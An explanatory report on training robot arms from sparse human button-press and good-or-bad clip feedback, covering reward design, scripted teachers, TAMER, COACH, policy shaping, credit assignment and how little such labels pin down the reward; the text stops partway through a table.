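# Teaching robot arms with sparse button-press feedback: what yes-or-no signals can and cannot convey

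## A robot arm, a reward function and a person with a button

A robot arm can learn a task by trial and error if something scores its attempts. A person can provide the scores by watching the arm and pressing a button, key or mouse to signal "good", "bad" or "done". A learning algorithm turns those presses into a rule for scoring behaviour and uses that rule to train the arm. The method appeals mainly because pressing a button takes no programming skill. But each press gives only a single yes or no, while the arm makes hundreds of small decisions in every attempt.

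### An arm that learns to open a drawer

For a robot arm in front of a closed drawer, the *state* is the situation at one instant: where the gripper is, how far apart its fingers are and where the drawer's handle is. *Meta-World* (Yu, Quillen and colleagues, 2019), a widely used set of simulated arm tasks, encodes what the robot observes as 39 numbers. These cover the gripper, up to two objects, the same measurements one step earlier and the position of the goal. An *action* is one small command. In Meta-World it consists of four numbers between −1 and 1, three to move the gripper through space and one to drive its fingers. A *policy* is the rule the robot uses to choose its next action from what it observes, and in practice it is nearly always a neural network.

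A *reward function* gives each situation and action a number. The *return* is the sum of those numbers over an attempt, usually with later rewards discounted:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

With a discount factor of γ = 0.99, the value Yu and colleagues used, a reward 200 steps away counts for about 13% as much as the same reward now. Reinforcement learning adjusts the policy to increase the expected return. Only the reward function defines the task during training, so if it is wrong, the arm gets steadily better at the wrong task.

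When nobody has written a reward function, an algorithm can fit one to human feedback. The fitted function, called a *reward model*, is again usually a neural network. It takes a state and an action and outputs a number, which the arm then trains on as if it were the real reward.

### Why not just write the reward down?

The simplest reward for the drawer is 1 when it is open and 0 otherwise. This is a *sparse reward*, meaning the arm receives it only when it completes the task. *ATraDiff* (2024) uses this kind of reward for Meta-World tasks. A sparse reward is easy to specify correctly, but the arm can easily learn nothing from it. Until the arm happens to open the drawer, every attempt has a return of zero, so an attempt that hooked the handle and then slipped scores the same as one that never came near it. *Few-Shot Preference Learning for Human-in-the-Loop RL* (Hejna and Sadigh, 2022)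 similarly notes that rewarding a robot only once a door is open hampers exploration and increases the amount of experience the robot needs.

A *dense reward* pays for progress along the way. Meta-World's reward for its Drawer Open task is

r = 5 × [ L(handle to target) + L(gripper to handle) ]

where L is 1 when a distance lies within a set bound and falls off smoothly beyond it. The first term reaches its maximum when the handle is within 2 cm of its target position. The second does so when the gripper is within 1 cm of the handle, on a scale that triples horizontal errors. A perfect step earns 10.

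An arm that rests its gripper on the handle and never pulls still gets 5 points a step from the second term, half the maximum. Over 500 steps that comes to 2,500 points before discounting. Opening the drawer scores higher, so a learner that explores enough should discover this, and Yu and colleagues confirmed that soft actor-critic, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, learns all 50 of their tasks to some degree. But someone had to choose the fives, the centimetres and the factor of three, and then do it again for the next task. Kharyal, Muslimani and Taylor (2026), in *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error*, describe ordinary reward design as informal trial and error, in which practitioners adjust the function until the robot's behaviour looks acceptable. They add that the difficulty arises even in problems small enough to write out as a table.

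Meta-World's own history is a good illustration. McLean, Chatzaroulas and colleagues (2025), in *Meta-World+*, found that the benchmark has had two sets of dense rewards, and that at some point the newer set simply overwrote the older one. For picking up and placing an object, the old reward peaks at around 1,200 per step and the new one at 10. The arm and the tasks stayed the same. Yet when McLean and colleagues trained one algorithm, PaCo, on ten tasks at once, it scored 26.2% success with the old rewards and 73.6% with the new. Competent people wrote both sets for the same purpose. (There is a nuisance here for anyone who compares papers: scores from the two versions do not belong in the same table, and researchers have put them there anyway.)

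Human feedback is an alternative to writing the formula. A person who cannot write down L can still see the drawer opening, and a reward model fitted to that person's judgements can score every step.

### Benchmarks, and what counts as success

Most of the manipulation results come from Meta-World. Its 50 tasks all use a simulated Sawyer, a single industrial arm, at a table with everyday objects such as drawers, doors, windows, pegs, a hammer and a coffee machine. Object and goal positions vary between attempts. Robosuite, another simulated suite, offers several arm models and tasks such as lifting a block, opening a door or fitting a nut over a peg.

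Work on physical arms tends to cover fewer and simpler tasks than work in simulation, and inserting a part into a socket is a popular one. With a physical arm, no simulator supplies the exact position of every object, so a hand-written reward needs sensors to compute it. Hejna and Sadigh see this as an advantage of human feedback, which can do without some of those sensors. They tested their method on a Franka Panda arm with two tasks, reaching to a point and pushing a block, and measured distance from the goal. In the reaching task, their method ended an average of about 6 cm from the goal, against 10 to 13 cm for PEBBLE, an earlier algorithm that learns from comparisons. They had pre-trained the reward models on artificial labels and learned the policies in simulation before moving them to the arm, so a test on a real robot does not necessarily mean that a person provided the labels.

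Performance is usually measured by the *success rate*, the share of test attempts in which the robot completes the task. Meta-World decides whether an attempt succeeded with a yes-or-no test on positions. In Drawer Open, the handle must come within 3 cm of its target, while Door Open allows 8 cm. This test has to be separate from the reward, because the parked gripper collects its 2,500 points with a success rate of zero. To measure the rate for a policy trained on several tasks, McLean and colleagues ran 50 test attempts per task, one for each goal location, and repeated the training with ten random seeds.

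Success rates are less comparable than they look. *Efficient Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning with Cross-Task Policy Guidance* (2025) tested Meta-World's built-in rule-based policies, which do not learn. On the Disassemble task, the rule-based policy succeeded in 50% of attempts with a limit of 150 steps and in 91% with a limit of 200. Papers also differ in which rate they report. Yu and colleagues give maximum success rates, which hide any later decline in performance, whereas Katkuri, Kawada and Wachs (2026) give final rates in *Beyond Pairwise Feedback*.

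In this report, a *press* always means the person's signal about what the robot did. Several Meta-World tasks are also called "Button Press" (from the front, from above, or with a wall in the way), but in those the arm pushes a button on the simulated table. These tasks are popular tests for learning from feedback, so a paper can report Button Press results even if no human touched a button.

### What a press is about

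Suppose the arm gets the drawer open at step 300 and then holds still. At step 310 the person presses "good". The press could refer to any of these:

- the current action, in which case the person has just praised holding still;
- a whole clip, say the last 50 steps, which takes in the successful pull and also the idling after it;
- the final outcome, in which case "good" means that the drawer is open and passes no judgement on how it got that way.

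The algorithm should learn something different from the same button press, made at the same moment, depending on what the person is judging. A press about an action labels one state and one action. A press about a clip labels a stretch of behaviour, so it constrains something like the sum of the rewards in the clip, but not how that sum divides among the steps. A press about the outcome is a *success label*, a yes-or-no mark on whether the task is complete, and it can train a success classifier, a network that predicts the same mark for new situations. The signal doesn't show which of these the person meant, so the designer has to settle it through the instructions to the person and the mathematics of the algorithm, which should agree. An algorithm that treats outcome presses as praise for the current action will teach the arm to stand still beside open drawers, which is harmless, and perhaps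 beside closed ones too, which leaves the task undone.

The term *sparse feedback* is also ambiguous. It means human signals that are rare compared with the number of robot actions, but they can be rare in several ways. The person may press the button only a few times per attempt, say five times in 500 steps, and the algorithm then has to work out which earlier actions each press refers to, a problem known as *credit assignment*. The person may give only one label per attempt, so that a single yes or no has to cover all 500 steps. Or the person may give few labels in total, such as 50 across all attempts.

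Feedback can be infrequent without being scarce in total, and the reverse is also possible. Someone who labels each of 5,000 attempts once gives only one signal per 500 actions, but the reward model has 5,000 examples to learn from. Someone else might press at every one of the first 200 steps and then leave. Those presses leave little doubt about which actions they refer to, but they cover less than half of one attempt, and the arm may never have touched the drawer in that time. Collecting more labels helps a great deal in the second case. In the first, it may be better to ask for labels on shorter parts of each attempt.

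Sparse feedback is also different from a sparse reward, because how often a person presses the button doesn't determine how often the reward function gives a reward. A reward model fitted to 50 presses still outputs a number at every step, so sparse feedback can produce a dense reward, though not necessarily a good one.

The main alternative to a button press is the *pairwise preference*, in which a person picks the better of two attempts or two *segments* (short clips, often 50 steps long). A reward model learns from these choices to give the chosen clip a higher total reward. Training usually relies on the Bradley-Terry model, which converts the difference between the two totals into the probability that the person picks one clip over the other.

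### Scripted teachers

Much of the evidence on learning from human feedback comes from experiments without humans. These experiments use a *scripted teacher*, a program that calculates simulated feedback from the benchmark's true reward. The learning algorithm receives only this feedback, not the reward itself.

Researchers use scripts in place of people mainly because human judging takes so long. According to Hejna and Sadigh, PEBBLE needs 25,000 comparisons to learn to open a drawer. If a person needed five seconds for each, one training run would take about 35 hours of uninterrupted judging. Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021) average over ten runs per condition in *B-Pref*, a benchmark for learning from preferences, which at that rate would take about 350 hours per condition. They also point out that nobody has access to the reward function in a person's head, so a policy trained by real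 people can't be checked against a true return, whereas one trained by a script can.

The simplest scripted teacher adds up the true reward over each of two clips and returns the clip with the larger total, every time. Lee and colleagues call this the Oracle and consider it unrealistic, so they built five flawed versions:

- Mistake gives the wrong answer with a probability of 10%.
- Skip discards the pair if neither clip earns enough true reward to be worth judging.
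- Equal declares a tie when the two totals are close.
- Myopic weights each step 0.9 times as heavily as the one after it, so that the last ten steps of a 50-step clip carry about 65% of the weight.
- Stoc, for stochastic, answers at random, with odds that favour the better clip more strongly as the gap widens.

*RIME* (2024) treats two clips as tied when their total rewards differ by less than a threshold. The threshold is the current policy's average return, multiplied by the clip's share of the attempt and then by 0.1. For 50-step clips from 500-step attempts, this is 1% of the average return. If the arm has been earning its 2,500 points per attempt by parking on the handle, the threshold is 25 points.

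A script can also simulate a person's button presses. It can run the success test and output "done" if the test passes, or add up a clip's true reward and output "good" if the total is above some threshold. Kharyal and colleagues, who work with ratings of single clips, used both simulated and human ratings.

Lee and colleagues switch on one flaw at a time in their scripts and concede that no single flaw may match how people really behave. The scripts probably differ from people more than that list of flaws suggests, because even the flawed ones have access to the exact true reward. When Hejna and Sadigh asked real people to compare pairs of clips that their algorithm had selected, the two clips often looked identical to them, and the researchers had to add a way to skip. *Preference Transformer* (2023) directly compares policies trained on labels from real people with policies trained on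 labels from scripts. On some easy tasks, such as simulated locomotion, the older methods did better with the scripted labels, and the paper concludes that tests on scripted teachers can mislead. A script's success rate is therefore best read as a measure of what an algorithm can do with answers derived from a known, dense, hand-written reward, which feedback from people is supposed to replace.

More recently, Katkuri and colleagues used another stand-in, GPT-5.6 Luna, a model that takes in both images and text. It ranked pictures of scenes from Meta-World tasks, including Drawer Open, by how far the task had progressed. Those labels come from neither a person nor the true reward, so the model can misjudge a picture in ways that no setting of Lee and colleagues' script would reproduce.

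## Presses given while the robot moves

Suppose a robot arm is five moves away from the handle of a closed drawer. A person presses "good" each time it moves closer and does nothing when it moves away. Each press is about a single action, but an algorithm can use the presses in different ways. It can add them up as reward, learn to predict them, treat them as a comparison with the arm's usual behaviour, or count them as votes for an action. Depending on that choice, the arm can learn from the same presses to go straight to the drawer or to rock back and forth in front of it forever. Researchers developed most of these methods on grid worlds and video games, so there is little evidence from robot arms.

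### Presses as reward

The obvious approach is to count "good" as a reward of 1 and silence as 0, and then train the arm to maximise its return. Suppose the discount factor is 0.95 and the attempt ends when the arm reaches the handle. An arm that goes straight there earns

1 + 0.95 + 0.95² + 0.95³ + 0.95⁴ ≈ 4.5

An arm that moves one step forward, one step back, and so on forever, gets a press on every other move:

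1 + 0.95² + 0.95⁴ + … = 1 / (1 − 0.95²) ≈ 10.3

The better the algorithm is at maximising return, the more reliably the arm will rock back and forth. A person would presumably lose patience with this, but a reward model fitted to her earlier presses keeps rewarding the motion after she has left.

MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, call these loops positive reward cycles and cite earlier research in which they often appeared. Knox and Stone ran some of the main experiments, varying the discount factor in a grid world and in mountain car, a standard simulated driving task. Poole and Lee (2021), who review the results in *Towards Interactive Reinforcement Learning with Intrinsic Feedback*, report that agents that took future presses into account coped better when the layout of the grid changed, but also began to exploit the feedback.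 They attribute the exploitation to people's tendency to praise more than they criticise.

In theory, the loop in the drawer example is fairly easy to break. With a discount factor below about 0.86, finishing earns more than rocking, although the arm then gives little weight to anything more than a few moves ahead. Pressing "bad" for each backward move also helps, because the rocking arm then earns 1 − 0.95 + 0.95² − …, which is only about 0.5. Li, Gomez and colleagues (2019) give some support for this in *Improving Interactive Reinforcement Agent Planning with Human Demonstration*. One of them trained agents to find the shortest route in a 30-cell grid world, even with a discount factor of 0.99, and between 75% and 82% of the feedback was negative. But this trainer understood the algorithm, and pressing only "good" would not have protected the agent in the same way.

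Knox and Stone addressed this by making the task continuing, so that reaching the goal no longer cuts off future reward. If the drawer closes and the arm returns to its starting position after each success, going straight in earns a press on every move, for a return of 20. This is more than rocking earns if the reset is quick, but if the reset takes seven or more moves without a press, rocking earns more. A physical drawer also needs someone to close it after each success.

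### Predicting the press

Knox and Stone's own framework, TAMER (Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement), avoids the loop by not adding up presses at all. It fits a function Ĥ(s, a) that predicts the person's signal H for an action a in a state s, by making the squared error

(H − Ĥ(s, a))²

as small as possible. The robot then takes whichever action has the highest predicted signal. In the drawer example, Ĥ comes out near 1 for moving forward and near 0 for moving back, so the arm moves forward from every position and arrives in five moves.

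This is equivalent to reinforcement learning with a discount factor of zero, where the robot ignores future rewards. It works because people already consider an action's long-term consequences when they judge it, as *Correct Me if I am Wrong* (Chisari, Welschehold and colleagues, 2021) points out. For example, a person presses "good" when the robot hooks a finger around the handle because they know the drawer will then open.

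According to Poole and Lee, TAMER agents learned quickly at first in simple tasks such as Tetris, but an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm eventually did better. In *Facial Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Dibeklioğlu and colleagues, 2020), 561 visitors to an Amsterdam science museum, aged 6 to 72, used TAMER to train a character in a Mario-style game by pressing keys. A later version, Deep TAMER, uses a deep neural network for Ĥ and can work directly from images. Poole and Lee report that people used it to train agents within 15 minutes to beat human experts at Atari Bowling, but that it struggled in more complex 3D environments.

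### Praise depends on what the robot did before

TAMER assumes that a person reacts to the same action in the same way however skilled the robot is. MacGlashan and colleagues tested this with online participants, who trained a virtual dog to cross a grid to a goal without stepping on forbidden cells. They told each participant that the dog was already "bad", "alright" or "good" at the task. For two rounds, the dog behaved as described. In the third round, every dog took the "alright" route, which avoided the forbidden cells but was longer than necessary.

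Participants rated each step on a slider from −50 to 50. For the first step of the third round, the average rating was +9.8 if the dog had previously been bad, −18.3 if it had been alright and −10.8 if it had been good. The dog took the same step from the same cell every time, but people rewarded or punished it depending on what they had seen before. A yes-or-no button would have recorded the sign of each rating.

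The *advantage* behaves in a similar way. It measures how much better an action is than what the current policy would do on average:

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

An action's advantage is Q − V, where Q is the expected return if the robot takes that action and then follows its policy, and V is the expected return if it just follows its policy. Suppose that reaching directly for the drawer handle has a Q of 1, a roundabout route has 0.6 and backing away has 0. While the arm nearly always backs away, V is close to 0, so the roundabout route has an advantage of about +0.6. Once the arm nearly always reaches directly, V is close to 1, and the roundabout route's advantage falls to about −0.4.

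MacGlashan and colleagues built this into COACH (Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans). Policy-gradient algorithms, a standard family of reinforcement learning methods, adjust a policy's parameters θ in proportion to an estimate of the advantage. COACH replaces the estimate with the person's feedback f:

θ ← θ + α · f · ∇ log π(a | s)

∇ log π(a | s) is the direction in which to change the parameters to make the action more likely, and α sets the size of the change. The action becomes more likely if f is +1 and less likely if f is −1. COACH doesn't need a reward model, and it never adds presses into a return, so the arm can't accumulate reward by rocking.

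MacGlashan and colleagues taught five behaviours to a TurtleBot, a small wheeled robot that used camera images to choose an action every 33 milliseconds. Poole and Lee report that COACH learned each behaviour within two minutes, while TAMER failed on those that the trainer had to build up from simpler ones.

MacGlashan and colleagues show that COACH's basic update converges to a local optimum if the feedback equals the advantage, but a person with a button supplies only a sign and has to guess the robot's current policy by watching it. In *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace*, Shah, Halpern and colleagues (2021) find that COACH can perform sub-optimally when the feedback represents a reward, the correct policy or the advantage. They propose a variant that updates by episode and prove that it converges for all three kinds of feedback.

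### Presses as votes

Griffith, Subramanian and colleagues, in *Policy Shaping*, treat a press as evidence about whether an action is right. Suppose the teacher labels actions correctly with probability C, and D is the number of "good" presses minus the number of "bad" presses for an action in a given state. The probability that the action is right is then

C^D / (C^D + (1 − C)^D)

If a teacher is right 80% of the time, one net "good" press gives a probability of 0.80 that the action was good, two give 0.64 / (0.64 + 0.04) ≈ 0.94, and three give 0.98. Only the difference between the number of "good" and "bad" presses matters, so twelve "good" presses and ten "bad" ones give the same result as two "good" presses.

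This formula treats each action separately. If exactly one action in each state can be right, the probability for each action also depends on the presses given for the others. For an arm that can move in six directions, two "good" presses for moving forward give that direction a probability of about 76%, and the other five share the rest. Griffith and colleagues' algorithm, called Advise, multiplies these probabilities by those of a policy learned from the task's own reward. In the drawer example, more "good" presses raise the estimated probability that forward is right, but they don't give the robot an incentive to go back and collect another.

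Griffith and colleagues tested Advise on tiny versions of the video games Pac-Man and Frogger, with a scripted teacher that used hand-labelled correct actions. With a perfect script, Advise scored 0.45 in Frogger on a scale where zero is the performance of a learner without feedback. Adding the same feedback to the reward scored 0.11. But when the script labelled half the actions with 80% accuracy, a method that used feedback to bias the choice of action did better than Advise in Pac-Man.

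Counting votes also requires the robot to return to the same state, which an arm with continuous joint positions almost never does. *Policy Shaping in Continuous State Spaces*, by Wei, Kessler Faulkner and Thomaz, therefore uses a neural network to generalise the feedback to new states. In simulated experiments, the method matched or beat the alternatives on average.

### Adding presses to a task reward

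If the drawer task already has a sparse reward, presses can help the arm reach it for the first time. Arakawa, Kobayashi and colleagues (2018), in *DQN-TAMER*, train two separate functions. One, Q, estimates future task reward, and the other, Ĥ, predicts the human signal as in Deep TAMER. The agent takes the action with the highest value of

α_q · Q(s, a) + α_h · Ĥ(s, a)

The weight α_h shrinks towards zero during training, so human feedback steers exploration early on, but eventually only the task reward matters. Any loop that the feedback encouraged should therefore fade. In simulated maze and taxi tasks, combining human feedback with the task reward led to faster learning and better performance than using either alone, but a script provided the feedback in those comparisons.

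*FRESH* (Xiao, Clark and colleagues, 2020) adds predicted feedback to the reward itself. A person watches recordings of an agent playing an Atari game, slowed down if necessary, and marks actions and states as good or bad. A network trained on these labels then gives the agent a small bonus for actions and states it predicts to be good. In Bowling, the agents averaged 187 points, 21.4% more than a human expert, and in Skiing they matched the expert.

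Xiao and colleagues ran into the loop problem early in training, when the bonus could lead the agent to cycle through the same states. They added a penalty whenever the state barely changed, which should stop an agent that jitters in place, though perhaps not one that travels in a wide circle. They suggest *potential-based* rewards as a more principled solution. These assign each state a value Φ and reward each move by γΦ(new state) − Φ(old state), so retreating takes away the reward the arm gained by approaching. A person who praises every approach and ignores every retreat does not subtract anything for the retreats.

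Kim, Shin and Jang (2025), in *Accelerating Reinforcement Learning via Error-Related Human Brain Signals*, apply the same idea to a simulated seven-joint arm that must move an object past obstacles. They replace the button with electroencephalography (EEG), which records brain activity through electrodes on the scalp. A classifier estimates the probability p that a person has just seen the robot make a mistake, and the arm receives

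task reward + α · (0.5 − p)

Without the brain signal, the arm succeeded in 22% of attempts. It succeeded in 37% with α = 0.3, but in only 14% with α = 0.5. The standard deviations are between 32 and 45 percentage points, so these differences are very uncertain.

Kim and colleagues attribute the drop at α = 0.5 to noise in the brain signals, which they think made the arm too cautious. Another possible cause is the reward formula, which rewards the arm for every step on which p is below 0.5, so taking longer can increase the total reward. A bigger concern is that nobody watched this arm learn, because the recordings came from an existing dataset of twelve people watching a robot. The paper describes feeding the recordings through the classifier in sequence but doesn't explain how a recorded reaction could correspond to what the simulated arm had just done.

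### Which movement did the person mean?

People take time to react. MacGlashan and colleagues put the usual delay at 0.2 to 0.8 seconds, by which time the robot may be doing something else. TAMER handles this by dividing each press among recent actions. If f(x) is the probability density of a delay of x seconds, an action's share of the credit is

credit = ∫ f(x) dx, from (press time − action's end) to (press time − action's start)

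Suppose the arm makes a move every quarter of a second, the person presses "good" at 2.00 seconds and every delay between 0.2 and 0.8 seconds is equally likely. The press then refers to something that happened between 1.20 and 1.80 seconds:

| Move | Overlap with that period | Credit |
|---|---|---|
| 1.00–1.25 s | 0.05 s | 8% |
| 1.25–1.50 s | 0.25 s | 42% |
| 1.50–1.75 s | 0.25 s | 42% |
| 1.75–2.00 s | 0.05 s | 8% |

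One version of TAMER uses these shares as labels, so the second move gets a label of 0.42. Deep TAMER gives all four moves a label of 1 and uses the shares to weight the errors. With a single press, Ĥ would learn quite different values for the same move under the two versions, although further presses can add to the label in the first version.

An arm that receives 20 commands a second, like the one Chisari and colleagues used, executes 12 commands in the same 0.6 seconds, and each gets about 8% of the credit. Equal credit probably does little harm during a smooth reach, because neighbouring commands are nearly identical. But if the gripper closes on the handle halfway through, the algorithm credits the approach, the grasp and the start of the pull equally.

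How well an algorithm learns from feedback depends considerably on the delay it assumes. Poole and Lee report that Deep TAMER worked well when it treated all delays between 0.28 and 4 seconds as equally likely, and much worse with a differently shaped distribution. In scripted experiments by Arakawa and colleagues, algorithms that ignored the delay sometimes learned less well with feedback than without it. Their own method still worked when its assumed delays differed from the real ones.

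COACH instead shifts each press back by a fixed number of steps. The shift was 0.2 seconds in the original work. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2019), which extends COACH to deep networks, used just over a second for a different task and different trainers. COACH also keeps an *eligibility trace*, a running record of recent actions in which older ones count less. If the trace keeps 90% of its strength at each step, an action from ten steps earlier still has 35% of its original weight.

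### What silence means

The person at the drawer is silent when the arm moves away, so her silence means disapproval. Someone else might press "bad" when things go wrong and otherwise stay silent, in which case silence means approval. A third person may be silent because they have stopped watching.

COACH leaves the policy unchanged when there is no press. This is safe but slow, and it suits a person who praises a new skill at first and then stops, because the advantage of an action falls to zero as it becomes habitual. Several TAMER studies found that people press often early on and rarely later. An algorithm that records silence as a rating of 0 gradually lowers its predicted rating for the correct action as praise becomes rarer, and the robot may abandon what it has learned. MacGlashan and colleagues give an example of this with TAMER on their robot.

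Loftin and colleagues, whose work Li, Dibeklioğlu and colleagues summarise, designed algorithms that estimate a trainer's habits and use them to interpret silence. Suppose a trainer presses "good" after 80% of correct moves and "bad" after 20% of wrong ones. If correct and wrong moves are equally common, a move that gets no press has a 20% chance of being correct. For a trainer with the opposite habits, the chance is 80%. They found that these algorithms learned faster than ones that treated feedback as a numerical reward.

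### "Bad" doesn't identify the right motion

If an arm can only move forward or back, a "bad" press for one direction indicates the other. But a Meta-World action has four numbers. Even with just five settings for each, there would be 625 possible actions, and a "bad" press rules out only one.

A COACH-style update to a continuous policy can respond to the same "bad" press with opposite corrections. Such a policy typically has an average command, and the robot tries random variations around it. Suppose the average is 2 cm to the left. If the arm happens to move 3 cm to the left, a "bad" press shifts the average to the right. If the arm happens to move only 1 cm, the same press shifts the average further left. The person may have wanted the arm to go up. Many presses can average this out, but a single press doesn't convey the direction she wanted.

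A trainer also can't use a press to evaluate something the robot never does. Li, Gomez and colleagues note that if an agent never gets near its goal, the trainer can't reward the crucial final steps. When they had the trainer demonstrate the task once before giving feedback, the agent needed fewer presses and made fewer wrong moves before learning the best route.

Another solution is to let the person supply the missing direction. In a different method also called COACH, short for Corrective Advice Communicated by Humans, the person indicates how the action should change, for example "further left". According to *Continuous Control for High-Dimensional State Spaces* (2019), the algorithm also learns to predict these corrections and uses its predictions to decide how large each adjustment should be.

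Chisari and colleagues' method, CEILing (Corrective and Evaluative Interactive Learning), combines corrections with presses and offers the best evidence here on manipulation. The arm first learns from ten demonstrations, then practises while a person holds a gamepad. Every action counts as good, with a weight of 1, until the person presses a button to mark the behaviour as bad. Actions then have a weight of 0 until she presses again. She can also take over and steer the arm, and these corrections get extra weight because they are rare. The policy learns to imitate the recorded actions in proportion to their weights, so marking an action as bad removes it from the training data but doesn't push the policy away from it.

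Twelve people tried CEILing and several alternatives on a simulated Franka Panda arm, with about 20 minutes of training for each policy. The "corrections" column below shows Intervention Weighted Regression (IWR), which also imitates uncorrected actions but has no button for rejecting them. (In PushButton, it is the arm that pushes the button.)

| Task | Demonstrations only | With presses | With corrections | With both (CEILing) |
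|---|---|---|---|---|
| CloseMicrowave | 78% | 81% | 88% | 92% |
| PushButton | 25% | 41% | 92% | 94% |
| TakeLidOffSaucepan | 28% | 42% | 80% | 91% |
| UnplugCharger | 20% | 32% | 81% | 90% |
| Average | 38% | 49% | 85% | 92% |

On average, presses alone added 11 percentage points to what the arm had learned from demonstrations, while corrections added 47. Chisari and colleagues attribute the weak result for presses to imprecise timing and the poor quality of the robot's own actions. The design also limits presses, because an arm that only imitates its own approved actions has no source of better ones.

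Once people could make corrections, the button added another 7 points. Participants used it on only 1% to 7% of steps, and all of them reported that it helped when they couldn't steer the arm out of trouble. Less skilled participants benefited most.

The study also gives a rough idea of how much a robot can learn from the absence of corrections. HG-DAgger, another method in the comparison, learns only from corrections and discards everything else. It averaged 73%, against 85% for IWR, which treats uncorrected actions as good. IWR also weights corrections differently, so the extra data may not account for the whole 12-point difference.

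On a physical arm, CEILing succeeded in 98% of attempts at reaching, 98% at picking up a cube, 80% at pulling a plug and 78% at pushing a box, after at most 41 minutes of training per task. Its plug and box scores differ from IWR's by no more than one test attempt. Chisari and colleagues didn't try the press-only version on the physical arm because it had performed so poorly in simulation that they considered it unsafe.

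## One good-or-bad label for a whole clip or attempt

A person can also watch a recording of the arm and label it once, at the end. She doesn't have to react within a fraction of a second, and the algorithm doesn't have to interpret the moments when she presses nothing. But the algorithm needs a reward for every step, and a single yes or no covers all 50 steps of a clip, or all 500 of an attempt. The usual method for fitting step rewards to such labels takes a few lines of mathematics, and a fair amount of theory now describes how well it can work. Nobody derived that theory for a robot arm or tested it on one, so most of what follows concerns small artificial problems in which a program generates the labels.

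### Fitting step rewards to clip labels

Let r̂(s, a) be the reward model's output for action a in state s. For a clip of T steps, the algorithm adds up the outputs:

R̂ = r̂(s₁, a₁) + r̂(s₂, a₂) + … + r̂(s_T, a_T)

It then converts the total R̂ into p, the predicted probability that the person labels the clip "good", with the *sigmoid* function σ:

p = σ(R̂) = 1 / (1 + e^(−R̂))

A total of 0 gives a probability of 50%, a total of 1 gives 73%, and totals of 3 and −3 give 95% and 5%. If y is 1 for a "good" label and 0 for a "bad" one, the *cross-entropy* loss for the clip is

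loss = −y · log p − (1 − y) · log(1 − p)

If the reward model predicts a 95% chance that the person will press "good", the loss is 0.05 if she presses "good" and 3.05 if she presses "bad". Training adjusts the model to minimize the total loss over all labelled clips.

The derivative of this loss with respect to a step's reward is p − y for every step in the clip. If the model predicted 73% and the label was "bad", training pushes all 50 step rewards down equally hard, even for steps where the arm did nothing wrong. The algorithm can separate useful steps from useless ones only by comparing clips. Idling appears in both good and bad clips, so training pushes its reward both up and down, while pulling a hooked handle appears mostly in good clips, so training mostly pushes its reward up.

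Some methods average the step rewards instead of adding them. *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) does this for good-or-bad labels on 50-step clips. Its method, PREC, also groups users with similar tastes, and was tested on simulated walking and running robots with artificial label noise. When all clips are equally long, the sum and the average differ only by a constant factor, which the network can offset by rescaling its rewards. When lengths vary, the choice matters. At a reward of 0.1 per step, a 10-step clip totals 1 and a 50-step clip totals 5, so the sum gives probabilities of a good label of 73% and 99%, while the average gives 52% for both. The sum seems to suit a person who counts achievements, and the average one who judges how well the arm moves.

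Either way, zero marks the point at which the person is as likely to press "good" as "bad". A stricter person produces lower rewards at every step. If all attempts last 500 steps, subtracting the same amount from every step doesn't change which policy is best. But if an attempt ends as soon as the drawer opens, positive step rewards favor longer attempts, and negative ones favor shorter attempts. The person's strictness can then affect the arm's speed, which she may never have thought about.

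### What the labels leave open

Suppose every clip shows the arm approaching the handle for 20 steps, grasping it for 10 and pulling for 20, and the person's labels imply a total of 5. The labels then give a single equation for three unknown step rewards:

20 × approach + 10 × grasp + 20 × pull = 5

The label is consistent with a reward of 0.1 for every step, 0.25 for each pulling step and nothing for the rest, or 0.25 for each approaching step and nothing for the rest. An arm trained on the last of these can earn 125 points by spending all 500 steps on approaching, compared with 5 for opening the drawer, so training will push it to hover in front of the handle. More labels on clips of the same kind can't fix this, but a "bad" label on a clip that stops before the grasp can, which is a good reason to cut recordings at varied points.

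Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) study the general problem in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*. They call a reward function *partially identifiable* if other reward functions fit the data equally well, even with unlimited data. They consider this ambiguity harmless if any two reward functions that would produce the same data also lead to the same result in use, such as the same best policy. The hovering arm example fails this test because two reward functions that predict identical labels have different best policies. A cleverer network doesn't help, because anything computed from the labels alone has the same ambiguity.

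Some ambiguity does pass the test. Section 2 mentioned the potential-based term γΦ(new state) − Φ(old state) as a cure for reward loops. Over a whole attempt, these terms cancel in the return except at the first and last states. If Φ is zero at both, the return stays the same, so labels that depend only on the return can't reveal whether the reward function contains such a term. This ambiguity is harmless because potential terms also leave the best policies unchanged. Skalse and colleagues note that changing the reward for an impossible event also has no consequences. This stops being harmless once the event becomes possible. For example, if someone puts a cup in front of the drawer and no labelled clip showed a cup, the reward for knocking it over is whatever the network outputs.

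A label also doesn't show how good or bad a clip is, so two clips labelled "good" may differ a lot in quality. The sigmoid model can recover the difference only from how often each clip is labelled "good", which is 88% of the time for a clip with a total reward of 2 and 98% for one with a total of 4. In practice, most clips are labelled once, and a perfectly consistent person would give a clip the same label every time anyway. Such a person's labels also leave the scale of the rewards undetermined. Once a reward function puts every good clip above zero and every bad one below, doubling all its values reduces the loss further. The rewards therefore keep growing until training stops, unless the algorithm penalises large values. The gap between two good clips then depends more on the penalty, or on when training stopped, than on the person's labels.

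The ambiguity that seems most likely to matter in practice concerns trade-offs. Suppose a person wants the drawer open and doesn't want the arm to hit the cabinet. She labels three kinds of attempt:

| Drawer | Cabinet | Label |
|---|---|---|
| open | not hit | good |
| open | hit | bad |
| closed | not hit | bad |

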